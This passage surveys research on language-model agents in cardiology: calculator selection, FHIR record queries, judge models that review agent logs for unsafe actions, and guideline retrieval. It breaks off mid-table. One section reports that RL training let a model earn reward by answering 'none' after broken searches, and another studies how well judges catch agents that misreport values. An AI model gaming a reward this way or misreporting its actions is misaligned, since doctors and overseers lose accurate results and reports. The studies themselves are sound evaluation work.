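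A correct final number can hide errors too. In a points score, for instance, a missed risk factor and an invented one can cancel out. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under stricter marking that grades the choice of formula, the inputs and the calculation separately, so about 30% of the answers that had passed contained a faulty step.

### Choosing a calculator without being told which one

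Doctors are more likely to ask how worried they should be about a patient than to name a score and supply its inputs. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 questions of the first kind. The models had to choose the calculators, get the inputs from a hospital database, and calculate the results. They could also search the web for the calculators' rules and run Python code.

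Claude Opus 4.5 had the best results. It chose 66.7% of the expected calculators and found 71.1% of the required inputs, but only 33.9% of its calculated results were correct. GPT-5 scored 59.8%, 53.1% and 26.7% on the same measures. Part of the drop in accuracy from inputs to results is expected, because each result needs several inputs. If each input has a 71% chance of being right and errors are independent, all the inputs for a three-input score will be right only 36% of the time.

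Zhu and colleagues also blame the models' infrequent use of tools. Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web only about once in every 12 tasks, so it nearly always relied on its memory of the rules. They trained a smaller model, CalcMate-30B, to look up the rules and run code for each calculation. It searched more than eight times per task and found slightly more of the inputs than Claude did, but only 20.1% of its results were correct. The extra tool calls helped CalcMate, which had started at 6%, but didn't make up for its other weaknesses.

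Choosing a calculator is also partly a matter of opinion. GPT-5 drafted the expected sequences before people reviewed them, so some answers marked wrong may have used another reasonable score. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) adds tasks that use one calculator's result as an input to another, so an error in a kidney function estimate, for example, could carry over into a drug dose.

### How a model queries a hospital record

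Many hospitals exchange records through a standard called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). It divides a record into linked entries called resources. A diagnosis is a Condition, a laboratory result is an Observation, and a prescription is a MedicationRequest. A program searches the record by specifying the type of resource it wants and the criteria the results must meet.

For the man with atrial fibrillation, a model might send the query `Condition?patient=4711&code=I10`. This requests every diagnosis for patient 4711 with the code I10, which stands for high blood pressure in a widely used international system. The query could come back empty for several reasons:

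- The man has no high blood pressure.
- He has it, but nobody entered the diagnosis.
- The hospital uses a different coding system.
- The model typed the letter O instead of the zero.

In all four cases the server can return the same valid, empty list. A model that interprets this as "no high blood pressure" will pass the wrong input to the calculator, and the log will show two successful tool calls. One precaution is to request all the patient's diagnoses first. If this broad search returns twelve diagnoses and the narrow one returns none, the results at least confirm that the patient number works and show which codes the hospital uses.

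In the drug list, a MedicationRequest may contain the dose and a link to a separate Medication resource that holds the drug's name. A model that doesn't follow the link will find that the man takes 5 milligrams of a drug once a day, but not that the drug is amlodipine.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* describes an agent that learned to search records this way. The agent, based on Qwen3-8B, could fetch all of a patient's resources of one type and then filter them with Python code. This design avoids most malformed queries, but a misspelled test name in the code can still produce an empty list.

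The model made eight attempts at each training question, and another language model marked the final answers right or wrong. Training then made the actions in the successful attempts more likely. The best version left out questions where all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, since these gave no successful and failed attempts to compare.

With this training, Qwen3-8B improved from 19.7% to 76.7% on 424 test questions. Without it, o4-mini scored 46.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 51.9% and the much larger GLM-5 58.7%. Training also made Qwen3-8B more consistent. Before training, it got 47% of the questions right at least once in five tries, compared with about 20% on a single try. Afterwards, the figures were 80% and 77%.

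For 110 of the 424 test questions, the correct answer was that the record contained no match. Always answering "none" would therefore have scored 26%, more than the model scored before training. The model learned to give this answer first, and only later learned to find the information for the other questions. Because the reward depended on the final answer, a model that wrote a broken search and answered "none" could receive the same reward as one that had searched properly when the record contained no match.

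Most of the remaining failures involved links between resources, especially the link from a prescription to the drug's name. All the questions concerned the same 100 patients on a single server, so the study doesn't show how well the agent would work at a hospital that organizes its records differently.

### Questions that the record can't answer

In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when a patient's record can't answer a question. They wrote pairs of questions about real hospital records, which the agents searched with database queries and Python rather than FHIR. The record could answer the clean question in each pair. The noisy question changed one condition so that the record could no longer answer it. An agent passed the noisy question only if it declined to answer and its searches had found evidence for declining.

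One noisy question was about the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. The record contained an insulin dose at 9:00 and the high potassium result at 10:00, but no later dose. One agent reported the 9:00 dose, getting the order of the two events wrong.

Average success across seven large models fell from 62.2% on clean questions to 37.9% on noisy ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 78.3% to 55.8%, and Kimi-K2.5 from 82.4% to 37.1%. GPT-5.4 failed without any tool execution error on 42.4% of noisy requests, compared with 20.2% of clean ones. These cases made up about 96% of its failures on noisy requests, so checking only for error messages would have missed nearly all of them.

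Some of the drop comes from the stricter marking of noisy questions. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 81% of them but scored only 28.5%, because only about a third of its refusals had enough evidence behind them. The other refusals would still have spared a doctor a made-up answer. The evidence requirement is reasonable, though, because without it an agent could pass every noisy question by always refusing.

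GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent. Across both kinds of question, it succeeded at least once in four attempts on 82.4% of questions, but in all four on only 44.5%. Telling it to check the evidence more carefully made almost no difference on noisy questions (55.3%).

Training had a much larger effect. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 12.1% to 70.4% on clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on noisy ones. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B trained only on clean questions scored 1.1% on noisy ones. A model trained only on answerable questions apparently learns to answer every question, including unanswerable ones.

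### Checking the log for unsafe actions

Because so many failures produce no error message, some developers have a second language model, called a judge, review what the agent did. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six judges by making 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each copy containing one known error. In these runs, agents looked up results and ordered tests and drugs in a simulated FHIR record.

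Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and flagged the faulty ones no more often. When they also saw the agent's tool calls and the data returned from the record, they flagged only 7% of correct runs and caught most of the errors. Showing them the agent's reasoning as well didn't help overall, and it made them 18 percentage points worse at telling misreported values from correct ones.

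Ghafouri also tested a program with fixed rules, such as one that requires a potassium result before an order for potassium. The table shows the share of errors that the program and a majority of the six judges each caught.

| Error | Fixed rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
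| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97%, because each caught errors the other missed. Misreported values were the hardest to catch. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe, and nine of them noted that the value contradicted the record. Medical training didn't make the judges more reliable. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size missed none.

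The 97% comes from errors that Ghafouri designed, several of which the rules already covered. Ghafouri also used the same rules to select the correct runs, so the test could not measure how often the rules would wrongly flag correct work. Neither check would necessarily help the man with atrial fibrillation. A rule could require the agent to fetch his drug list before calculating the score, but the agent might still not recognize what amlodipine is for.

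False alarms also make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in 20 contained an error, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If only one run in 100 did, 25% would be correct, and doctors would have to investigate three false alarms for every real error.

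## How retrieval from guidelines and journals works, and how much it adds

A language model that has the correct stroke score for the man with atrial fibrillation still needs the guideline's recommendation for that score. It may have learned the current recommendation in training, or an older version. Retrieval gives the model the relevant text before it answers. How much this helps depends on whether the search finds the right text, whether that text was converted correctly from PDF, and how much of the information the model had already learned.

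### From a guideline to a ranked list of passages

The first step is to choose the documents. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, used 14 textbooks and 109 American and European guidelines and consensus documents, published between 2012 and 2024. A collection spanning so many years can include both versions of the stroke score unless someone removes the old one. Radke, Diller and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information*, kept only the newest European guideline on each topic. Guidelines on neighbouring topics still overlapped, so the researchers also told the model to prefer newer text.

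Software then splits the documents into passages. Tarabanis and colleagues limited each passage to 500 tokens, with a 20% overlap between neighbours. Because of the overlap, a short sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one passage.

Next, a program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the same program turns it into a vector too. The software then compares the question's vector with every passage's vector, usually by cosine similarity. If the question's vector is *q*, the passage's is *p*, and each contains *n* numbers, then

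similarity = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (√(*q*₁² + … + *q*ₙ²) × √(*p*₁² + … + *p*ₙ²))

Suppose a question about anticoagulants has the vector (2, 1, 0). A passage about anticoagulants has (4, 2, 1), and a passage about exercise has (0, 1, 3). The similarity is 10 / (√5 × √21) = 0.98 for the first passage and 1 / (√5 × √10) = 0.14 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Real vectors often have more than a thousand numbers.

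High similarity means that the question and the passage are about the same subject, but the passage may not answer the question. A sentence that recommends a drug and one that advises against it may have nearly the same vector.

### Matching by meaning or by keyword

The older alternative is keyword search, usually with a method called BM25. It scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare words. It can therefore distinguish "CHA2DS2-VA" from "CHA2DS2-VASc", which an embedding model might represent almost identically.

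Two tests gave conflicting results on whether BM25 or embedding models retrieve better. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 384 questions, each from a single passage in one of two German guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries. BM25 placed the original passage among its top five results for 82.0% of questions, compared with 78.4% for the best of four embedding models and 34.1% for the worst.

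Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, ran a similar test with 222 questions on American heart and diabetes guidelines. BM25 found the right section for 72.5% of questions, and an OpenAI embedding model found it for 79.7%. The same embedding model had scored 70.1% on the German guidelines. The difference in language may partly explain why the ranking reversed, and Vach and colleagues suggest that embedding models handle specialised medical words poorly. In both tests, a language model wrote the questions from the guideline text. Such questions tend to reuse the guideline's words, so keyword search may do worse on questions that doctors write themselves.

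Zhang and colleagues tried a third method, in which a language model read a short summary of every section and chose the relevant ones. Claude Sonnet 5 chose about four sections on average and included the right one for 93.2% of questions, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.4, which chose three. These figures are probably slightly too low, because finding the same advice in a different section counted as a miss.

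Many systems combine retrieval methods. Radke and colleagues first had a model write additional questions related to the doctor's. They then ran a vector search for all of these questions and a separate keyword search for the names of diseases and drugs. A ranking program scored the results for usefulness, and only the top ten went into the model's context. They found that too few results led to incomplete answers, while too many could cause the model to miss important text in the middle. The best number varies between systems, and CardAIc-Agents, for example, did best with three passages.

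### How splitting separates a recommendation from its class

European guidelines print their main advice in tables, where each row contains a sentence, a class and a level of evidence. Class I means the guideline recommends something, IIa that doctors should consider it, IIb that they may consider it, and III that they should not do it.

Suppose the doctor asks whether the man with atrial fibrillation needs an anticoagulant, and which kind. Three rows matter. The first two contain the score thresholds described earlier, for recommending an anticoagulant (class I) and for considering one (class IIa). The third prefers the newer anticoagulants to warfarin (class I), except in patients with a mechanical heart valve or a moderately to severely narrowed mitral valve. Several things can go wrong when software converts this page into passages:

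- If it reads the table column by column, it produces three sentences followed by "I, IIa, I". A split between the sentences and the classes then leaves the model with advice of unknown strength, although the wording often gives a clue.
- If the split falls just before "except", the search may return the preference for newer anticoagulants without the exception. The model could then recommend one to a patient with a mechanical valve.
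- If the advice is in a flowchart, the software may extract only the labels in the boxes, such as "score 1", "score 2 or more", "consider" and "recommend". The arrows that connect them are lines rather than text, so they disappear.

Models answering from memory also often get the strength of a recommendation wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions on four European heart guidelines without seeing the text. Another model compared each claim with retrieved passages and flagged apparent contradictions, and human reviewers confirmed 59 distinct errors. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers, such as thresholds or doses, and 22 involved a recommendation's strength, logic, class or level of evidence.

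Masimov and colleagues also tested two ways of splitting the guidelines. They had copied the tables by hand, with the class and level in separate fields. Three runs of the checker together caught 42 of the 59 errors, whether each table stayed whole or each recommendation became its own passage with its class attached. They caught 47 only when the researchers also limited the search to the relevant section of the right guideline, which they knew because they had written each question from a particular section. Once someone has transcribed the tables correctly, the size of the passages may matter less than searching the right section.

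### The Radke study

Radke and colleagues designed their system to address these problems. They never split tables, and they stored each passage with its chapter headings so that a sentence about dosing stayed attached to the disease it concerned. GPT-4 Vision described every flowchart and image in words, and the system searched those descriptions but could show the doctor the original figure. Another model wrote a short summary of each passage and some questions that the passage could answer. The system also stored vectors for the summaries and questions, which gave each passage several chances to match a search. People still had to correct errors from the PDF conversion.

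The researchers tested the system on 306 multiple-choice practice questions for the European cardiology exam. It scored 73.5%, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 44.0% for GPT-3.5. It scored higher than GPT-4 in 11 of 14 topics and the same in heart failure and pregnancy. In sports cardiology, it answered one fewer of the nine questions correctly.

The two GPT models seem to have answered 318 questions, because their overall and topic scores fit that total rather than the system's 306. If those 306 questions were among the 318, GPT-4 scored between 60.8% and 64.7% on them, and the system led by 9 to 13 points.

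Retrieval may not account for all of that lead. The system's prompt also instructed the model to work through each case step by step, and its answering model may have been newer than the GPT-4 in the comparison. But the answer key understated the system's accuracy, because some endocarditis questions followed the 2015 guideline and the system lost marks for giving the current advice.

### Fourteen models on the same cardiology questions

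Tarabanis and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, because each model answered the same questions with and without retrieval. They used 449 multiple-choice questions from the American College of Cardiology's self-assessment programme, which doctors use to prepare for their specialist exam. They left out questions with images. The average human user scored about 78%.

With retrieval, each model rewrote the question as a search query and received up to 15 passages. All 14 models improved, nine by a statistically significant amount. The table shows seven of the 14. Its last column uses the formula for corrections and reversals to show how much each model would gain if retrieval corrected 45% of its wrong answers and made 5% of its right answers wrong. These two rates are illustrative, because the real ones can't be calculated from the published totals.

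| Model | Alone | With retrieval | Gain in points | Gain at the illustrative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | 33 |
| Cohere Command | 32.3% | 50.6% | 18.3 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | 2 |

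The gains for Mistral Large 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were not significant. DeepSeek R1 answered only five or six more questions correctly with retrieval. A net gain of six could have come from correcting six wrong answers and adding no errors, or from correcting 26 and adding 20.

At the two illustrative rates, the gain in percentage points is 45 minus half the starting accuracy, so it shrinks as starting accuracy rises and reaches zero at 90%. Gains calculated this way are close to the actual gains for five of the seven models. Command and Mistral gained much less than predicted, so the rates must differ between models.

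The gain for Llama 3.1 8B also overstates how much the cardiology content of the passages helped. Without retrieval, the model often chose answer A regardless of the question. With retrieval it stopped doing this, possibly just because the prompt had changed. Each model also wrote its own search query, so some of the differences between models reflect how well they searched rather than how well they used the results.

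### A larger gain on questions about specific guidelines

Retrieval should help more when questions concern details a model is unlikely to have memorised. Vach and colleagues wrote 85 questions in German about the stroke and neck-artery guidelines. These guidelines cover neurovascular medicine, which shares many drugs and risk factors with cardiology. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

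GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with five retrieved passages. Its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%, and the remaining answers in both conditions were inaccurate but unlikely to cause harm. Retrieval must therefore have corrected at least 32 of the 68 answers that were wrong or inaccurate without it. The researchers tested the other models only with retrieval, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among them, with 70.6% correct.

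The researchers then traced the cause of all 50 wrong answers that the four models gave with retrieval. In 40 of them, the search had failed to supply the right text. In some of these, it returned passages about surgery on the neck artery when the question was about stents, or the other way round. In others, a table had become unreadable or the relevant facts were scattered across several passages. The models misread or went beyond adequate text in only eight cases, for example by getting an age limit wrong. The remaining two errors came from badly phrased questions.

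A single researcher assigned these causes, but the result suggests that better searching would have prevented more errors than a better language model. The result doesn't cover answers that retrieval changed from right to wrong, because the study reports only totals. The next section covers how irrelevant passages can mislead a model that would otherwise have been right.

### Guideline text for a task that depends on an image

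Retrieval is harder to justify when the missing information is in an image. Kumar, Nandakumar and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology*. An angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries filled with dye, shows where an artery narrows but not how much the narrowing limits blood flow. To measure this, doctors can pass a pressure-measuring wire into the artery and compare the pressure beyond the narrowing with the pressure before it. The study used a ratio called iFR and counted a value of 0.89 or less as significant.

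GPT-5.2 estimated this ratio for 32 arteries from two still images of each and a summary of the patient's history. It made one estimate from this information alone and another with five short passages added from guidelines on heart disease and pressure measurement. The passages contained thresholds and general advice but nothing about the patient's artery.

| Measure | Without passages | With passages |
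|---|---|---|
| Average error in the ratio | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| Correlation with the measured ratio | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Significant narrowings identified | 23 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Other narrowings correctly cleared | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 90.6% |

Calling every narrowing significant would have scored 78.1%. The model scored lower than that without the passages and higher with them. The counts imply that the passages corrected six to eight of the eight wrong classifications and made one to three of the 24 right ones wrong. Each answer that became wrong was for a significant narrowing that the model had identified without the passages.

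Kumar and colleagues interpret this result cautiously, suggesting that the guideline text may have made the model apply the threshold more consistently and stopped it from overestimating mild narrowings. That could explain the smaller average error, but not why the model also became much better at ranking the arteries by severity. The AUC, which depends only on that ranking, rose from 0.58 to 0.93. If the passages had only shifted or rescaled the model's estimates, the ranking would have stayed the same.

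The improved ranking may be partly luck. The model made only one estimate per image with the passages and one without, and only seven arteries had no significant narrowing. Specialised software that measures the vessel and models the blood flow reached a correlation of 0.90 in a study of 330 arteries, so 0.83 from two still images and some general text is surprisingly high. Repeating the estimates and adding a condition with five unrelated passages would show whether the content of the guidelines made the difference.

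### What retrieval adds to newer models

Newer models have replaced those that Tarabanis and colleagues tested, and none of the studies discussed here repeats their comparison on the leading models of late 2026. Newer models still seem to make errors that retrieval could correct. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2% on a national specialist exam, barely above ChatGPT-4's 77.5%. In *CardioBench* (2026), which uses tasks from real cardiology care, the top model, GPT-5.4, scored only 62.55 out of 100. But one of the weakest areas was ECG interpretation, where retrieving a guideline passage can't replace measuring the ECG.

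Retrieval probably helps newer models most with advice that changed after their training. The CORA study, covered in a later section, found larger gains on recent cases.

The study by Masimov and colleagues reports the most detailed results for a 2026 model. GPT-5.4 made at least one confirmed error on 39 of the 160 guideline questions. Whenever the checking model flagged a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote it, up to three times. This fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct errors. But the checking model also flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and rewriting turned 15 of those into errors.

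The study reports that 1.7% of final answers still contained a genuine error, but that figure leaves out errors the checker never flagged. An internist who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found five wrong, a rate the researchers adjusted to 3.2% for all accepted claims. Across the whole experiment, that would mean about 450 undetected errors, compared with 284 that the checker flagged correctly. The system may well have missed more errors than it caught, though the estimate of 450 is rough, with a range of 95 to 963.

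### OpenEvidence against general models

OpenEvidence is a commercial service that answers doctors' questions with references to the medical literature. Tarabanis and colleagues gave it the same 449 questions, and it scored 81.3%. GPT-4o scored 80.9% without retrieval, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0% with retrieval. So the specialised service did no better than a general model with ordinary retrieval, at least on exam questions in 2025.

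Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about newer versions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence on two public benchmarks and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Physicians graded the answers to those 100 questions without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, objecting that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training. It also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which they deny. The objection about training matters less for the 100 questions based on physicians' queries.

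*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Cardiology was among the most common specialties. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

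OpenEvidence helped design and carry out this study's data collection and paid the physicians, and the questions came from its users. OpenEvidence's lead shrank to 14 points on questions from a public benchmark. Physicians also tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter in 83% of its comparisons.

Neither study measures what retrieval adds, because OpenEvidence differs from the general models in its underlying model, instructions and style as well as its access to journals. Testing OpenEvidence's own model with the search switched off would separate the effect of retrieval from those of the other differences.

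### Whether the quotes support the answer

Retrieval can also make an answer easier to check, because the model can quote the text it used. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 14 models and the four American heart and diabetes guidelines. Every model received the same retrieved sections and had to attach an exact quote to each clinical claim. Software checked whether the quotes were genuine, and another language model judged whether they supported the claims.

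| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that the quote fully supports | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotes were genuine, but most supported only part of the claim. A claim might name a drug, a dose and the patients who should take it, while the quote mentions only the drug. The last column shows how many more claims were fully supported after a second model searched the same sections for better quotes. This suggests that the guideline did support most of Claude Opus 5's claims and that the model had quoted too little of it.

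These figures matter because a doctor who sees a genuine quote beside a claim may assume that the quote supports every detail, even a dose that came from the model's memory rather than the source. The figures don't measure whether the answers were right.

### Searching journals instead of guidelines

A guideline collection is small enough to prepare in advance, but journals contain far more text, so a search has to find the few studies that matter. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026), published in the European Heart Journal – Digital Health, compared four AI tools (ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus and Scite) with PubMed, the standard medical database. The researchers ran several standard prompts on each of four cardiology topics, which differed in how established and how specific they were. Three specialists in heart rhythm disorders then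 rated every reference without knowing which tool had found it, and selected the key ones.

ChatGPT-5 ranked first of the five tools. About 90% of the articles it returned were relevant, and it found 60% of the key references. Scite ranked last; 20% of its articles were relevant, and it found 10% of the key references. The choice of tool affected the results far more than the wording of the prompt, which had no significant effect.

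Even the best tool missed about 40% of the key references. The true share could be higher if the specialists chose the key references only from what the five tools had found, because a study that every tool missed would not count. ChatGPT-5 also invented references when asked for long lists on new topics, where a doctor is least likely to notice. An agent that looks up each reference in PubMed before using it could catch most of the invented ones, but it would not recover studies that the search missed.

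In a separate comparison limited to clinical studies, ChatGPT-5's results overlapped by only 42% with those of systematic reviews done by people. Of the shared articles, 96% were highly relevant. The researchers conclude that the two approaches complement each other.

After a search finds articles, someone also has to decide which ones to use. *Evaluating ChatGPT and Claude for AI Assisted Title Abstract Screening* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this step, using 992 references about cardiovascular disease. GPT-5.5 rejected most of the relevant studies on its first attempt, and its choices shifted unpredictably when the researchers changed the prompt. Claude kept too many irrelevant studies. After the researchers revised the instructions, Claude met the standard required for a formal review of the evidence, but GPT-5.5 still fell short after three rounds of revision.

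## Why retrieved text can make an answer worse

A model that finds nothing useful can still answer from memory, so a poor search might seem harmless. But search software usually adds its top-ranked passages to the context whether or not they are relevant, and the model may then build its answer on them. Suppose the man with chest pain turns out to have heart failure with an ejection fraction of 41.7%, which counts as mildly reduced, and his doctor asks which drugs to start. The answer can go wrong at three points:

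- The search misses the passage on mildly reduced ejection fractions and returns several about weaker hearts.
- The search finds the right passage, but the model relies on one of the others.
- The model relies on the right passage but misuses it, for example by leaving out a warning about kidney function.

All three errors produce a wrong answer, so a test that scores only final answers can't tell them apart. They need different remedies, though, and better search software would help only with the first.

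### Checking each step separately

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answer 200 questions, once without retrieval and once with 16 retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts checked each step by hand, making 80,502 judgements. The questions covered general medicine rather than cardiology. Half had been sent by patients to an online service, and half resembled questions from the US medical licensing exam.

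Each question came with a list of "must-have" statements, the facts a complete answer needs. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them, even partly.

| Result of the search | All questions | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the 16 | 22% | 28% | 15% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Must-have statements that the passages supported | 33% | 40% | 26% |

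On average, only about 3.5 of the 16 passages were relevant. The search did worse on the exam-style questions, probably because their long histories and lists of symptoms give the software many irrelevant details to match.

The models then had to pick out the useful passages. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. Its precision, the share of cited passages that were relevant, was 41%, and its recall, the share of relevant passages that it cited, was 49%. Llama had a precision of 43% and a recall of 28%. Choosing passages at random would have given a precision of 22%, so both models could partly distinguish relevant from irrelevant text.

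The final answers were slightly worse with retrieval on every measure:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without any factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that were correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

In the largest drop, GPT-4o went from 136 error-free answers without retrieval to 124 with it. Some of that net loss of 12 could be chance, because both models ran with settings that make their answers vary between attempts, and the study had no second run without passages to measure that variation. The experts also agreed only moderately on which statements were correct. On the full set of exam-style questions, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed (71.1% without retrieval and 70.5% with it), while Llama's fell from 49.4% to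 45.8%. The study is quite convincing evidence that this kind of retrieval didn't help, but weaker evidence that it harmed GPT-4o.

The clearest sign of harm is in the must-have statements that none of the 16 passages supported. Llama included 51.3% of these when it answered without the passages but only 44.8% when it had them. Because the passages didn't mention these facts, Llama seems to have left out some that it could otherwise have given. GPT-4o's share fell less, from 64.2% to 62.1%.

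Some errors came from retrieved text that was accurate but about something else. GPT-4o correctly judged a level of 28 for the hormone prolactin to be normal, then called it abnormal after reading a passage with an upper limit of 25 that didn't apply to the case. When both models were asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, they answered from memory about a patient's symptoms, but with retrieval they gave the length of the flu season.

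### Filtering passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a filter that discards irrelevant passages before they reach the model. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' judgements. It kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. When GPT-4o did the filtering without this training, 70% of the passages it kept were relevant, but it discarded two thirds of the relevant ones.

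The other remedy was to rewrite the query. The model first answers from memory, and the software then searches for passages similar to that answer instead of the question. This can help because an answer often names the disease and the treatment, while the question may only describe symptoms. On one set of exam questions, the share of retrieved passages that the filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%. But a wrong first answer could lead the search to passages that seem to confirm it.

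The table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with 32 passages per question.

| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | With filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

Kim and colleagues highlight gains over no retrieval of 12 percentage points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA, but plain retrieval alone accounted for 9.2 and 4.4 of those points. The remedies made the biggest difference on MedQA, where plain retrieval lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and the improved version raised it by 6.8.

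With retrieval, GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve significantly on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. These gains are the best from six settings for the number of retrieved passages, so a hospital that had to choose the number in advance might see smaller ones.

### Whether a cardiology collection would do better

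Retrieval made these models worse on the general exam questions, but not in the study of cardiology board questions described earlier. In that study, Llama's score rose sharply with retrieval. GPT-4o's rose slightly, though that may have been chance.

The document collections probably explain part of the difference. The cardiology study's search covered a small set of textbooks and guidelines. Kim and colleagues searched 23.9 million PubMed articles and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, as well as textbooks, guidelines and a reference work for clinicians. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, which a cardiology collection wouldn't contain, and Llama described the character.

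The choice of search program seems to matter less. Kim and colleagues used MedCPT, which was built for biomedical text, and also tried BM25 and a newer embedding model. None of the three was consistently best across the five question sets, and filtering and rewriting helped with all three.

Even a small collection contains passages that are easy to confuse, such as the advice on neck-artery surgery and the advice on stents, which misled models in the German stroke study. Tests on guidelines also tend to make the search look better than it is, because researchers usually write the questions from the guideline, so the collection always contains an answer. But a doctor may ask about a patient whom no guideline covers, and the software will still return its top-ranked passages.

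The models in the Kim study date from 2024, and stronger models may be less affected by irrelevant text. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. In *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical questions, retrieval from a broad biomedical collection improved the models' reasoning, medical knowledge and overall usefulness, but made long answers slightly less readable.

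### The same models with and without one guideline

The best recent evidence on retrieval from a small collection comes from a study of oral cancer. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about a German guideline, posing each question with and without five passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which ones were generated with the passages. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that were invented or that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

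| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucinations alone | Hallucinations with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
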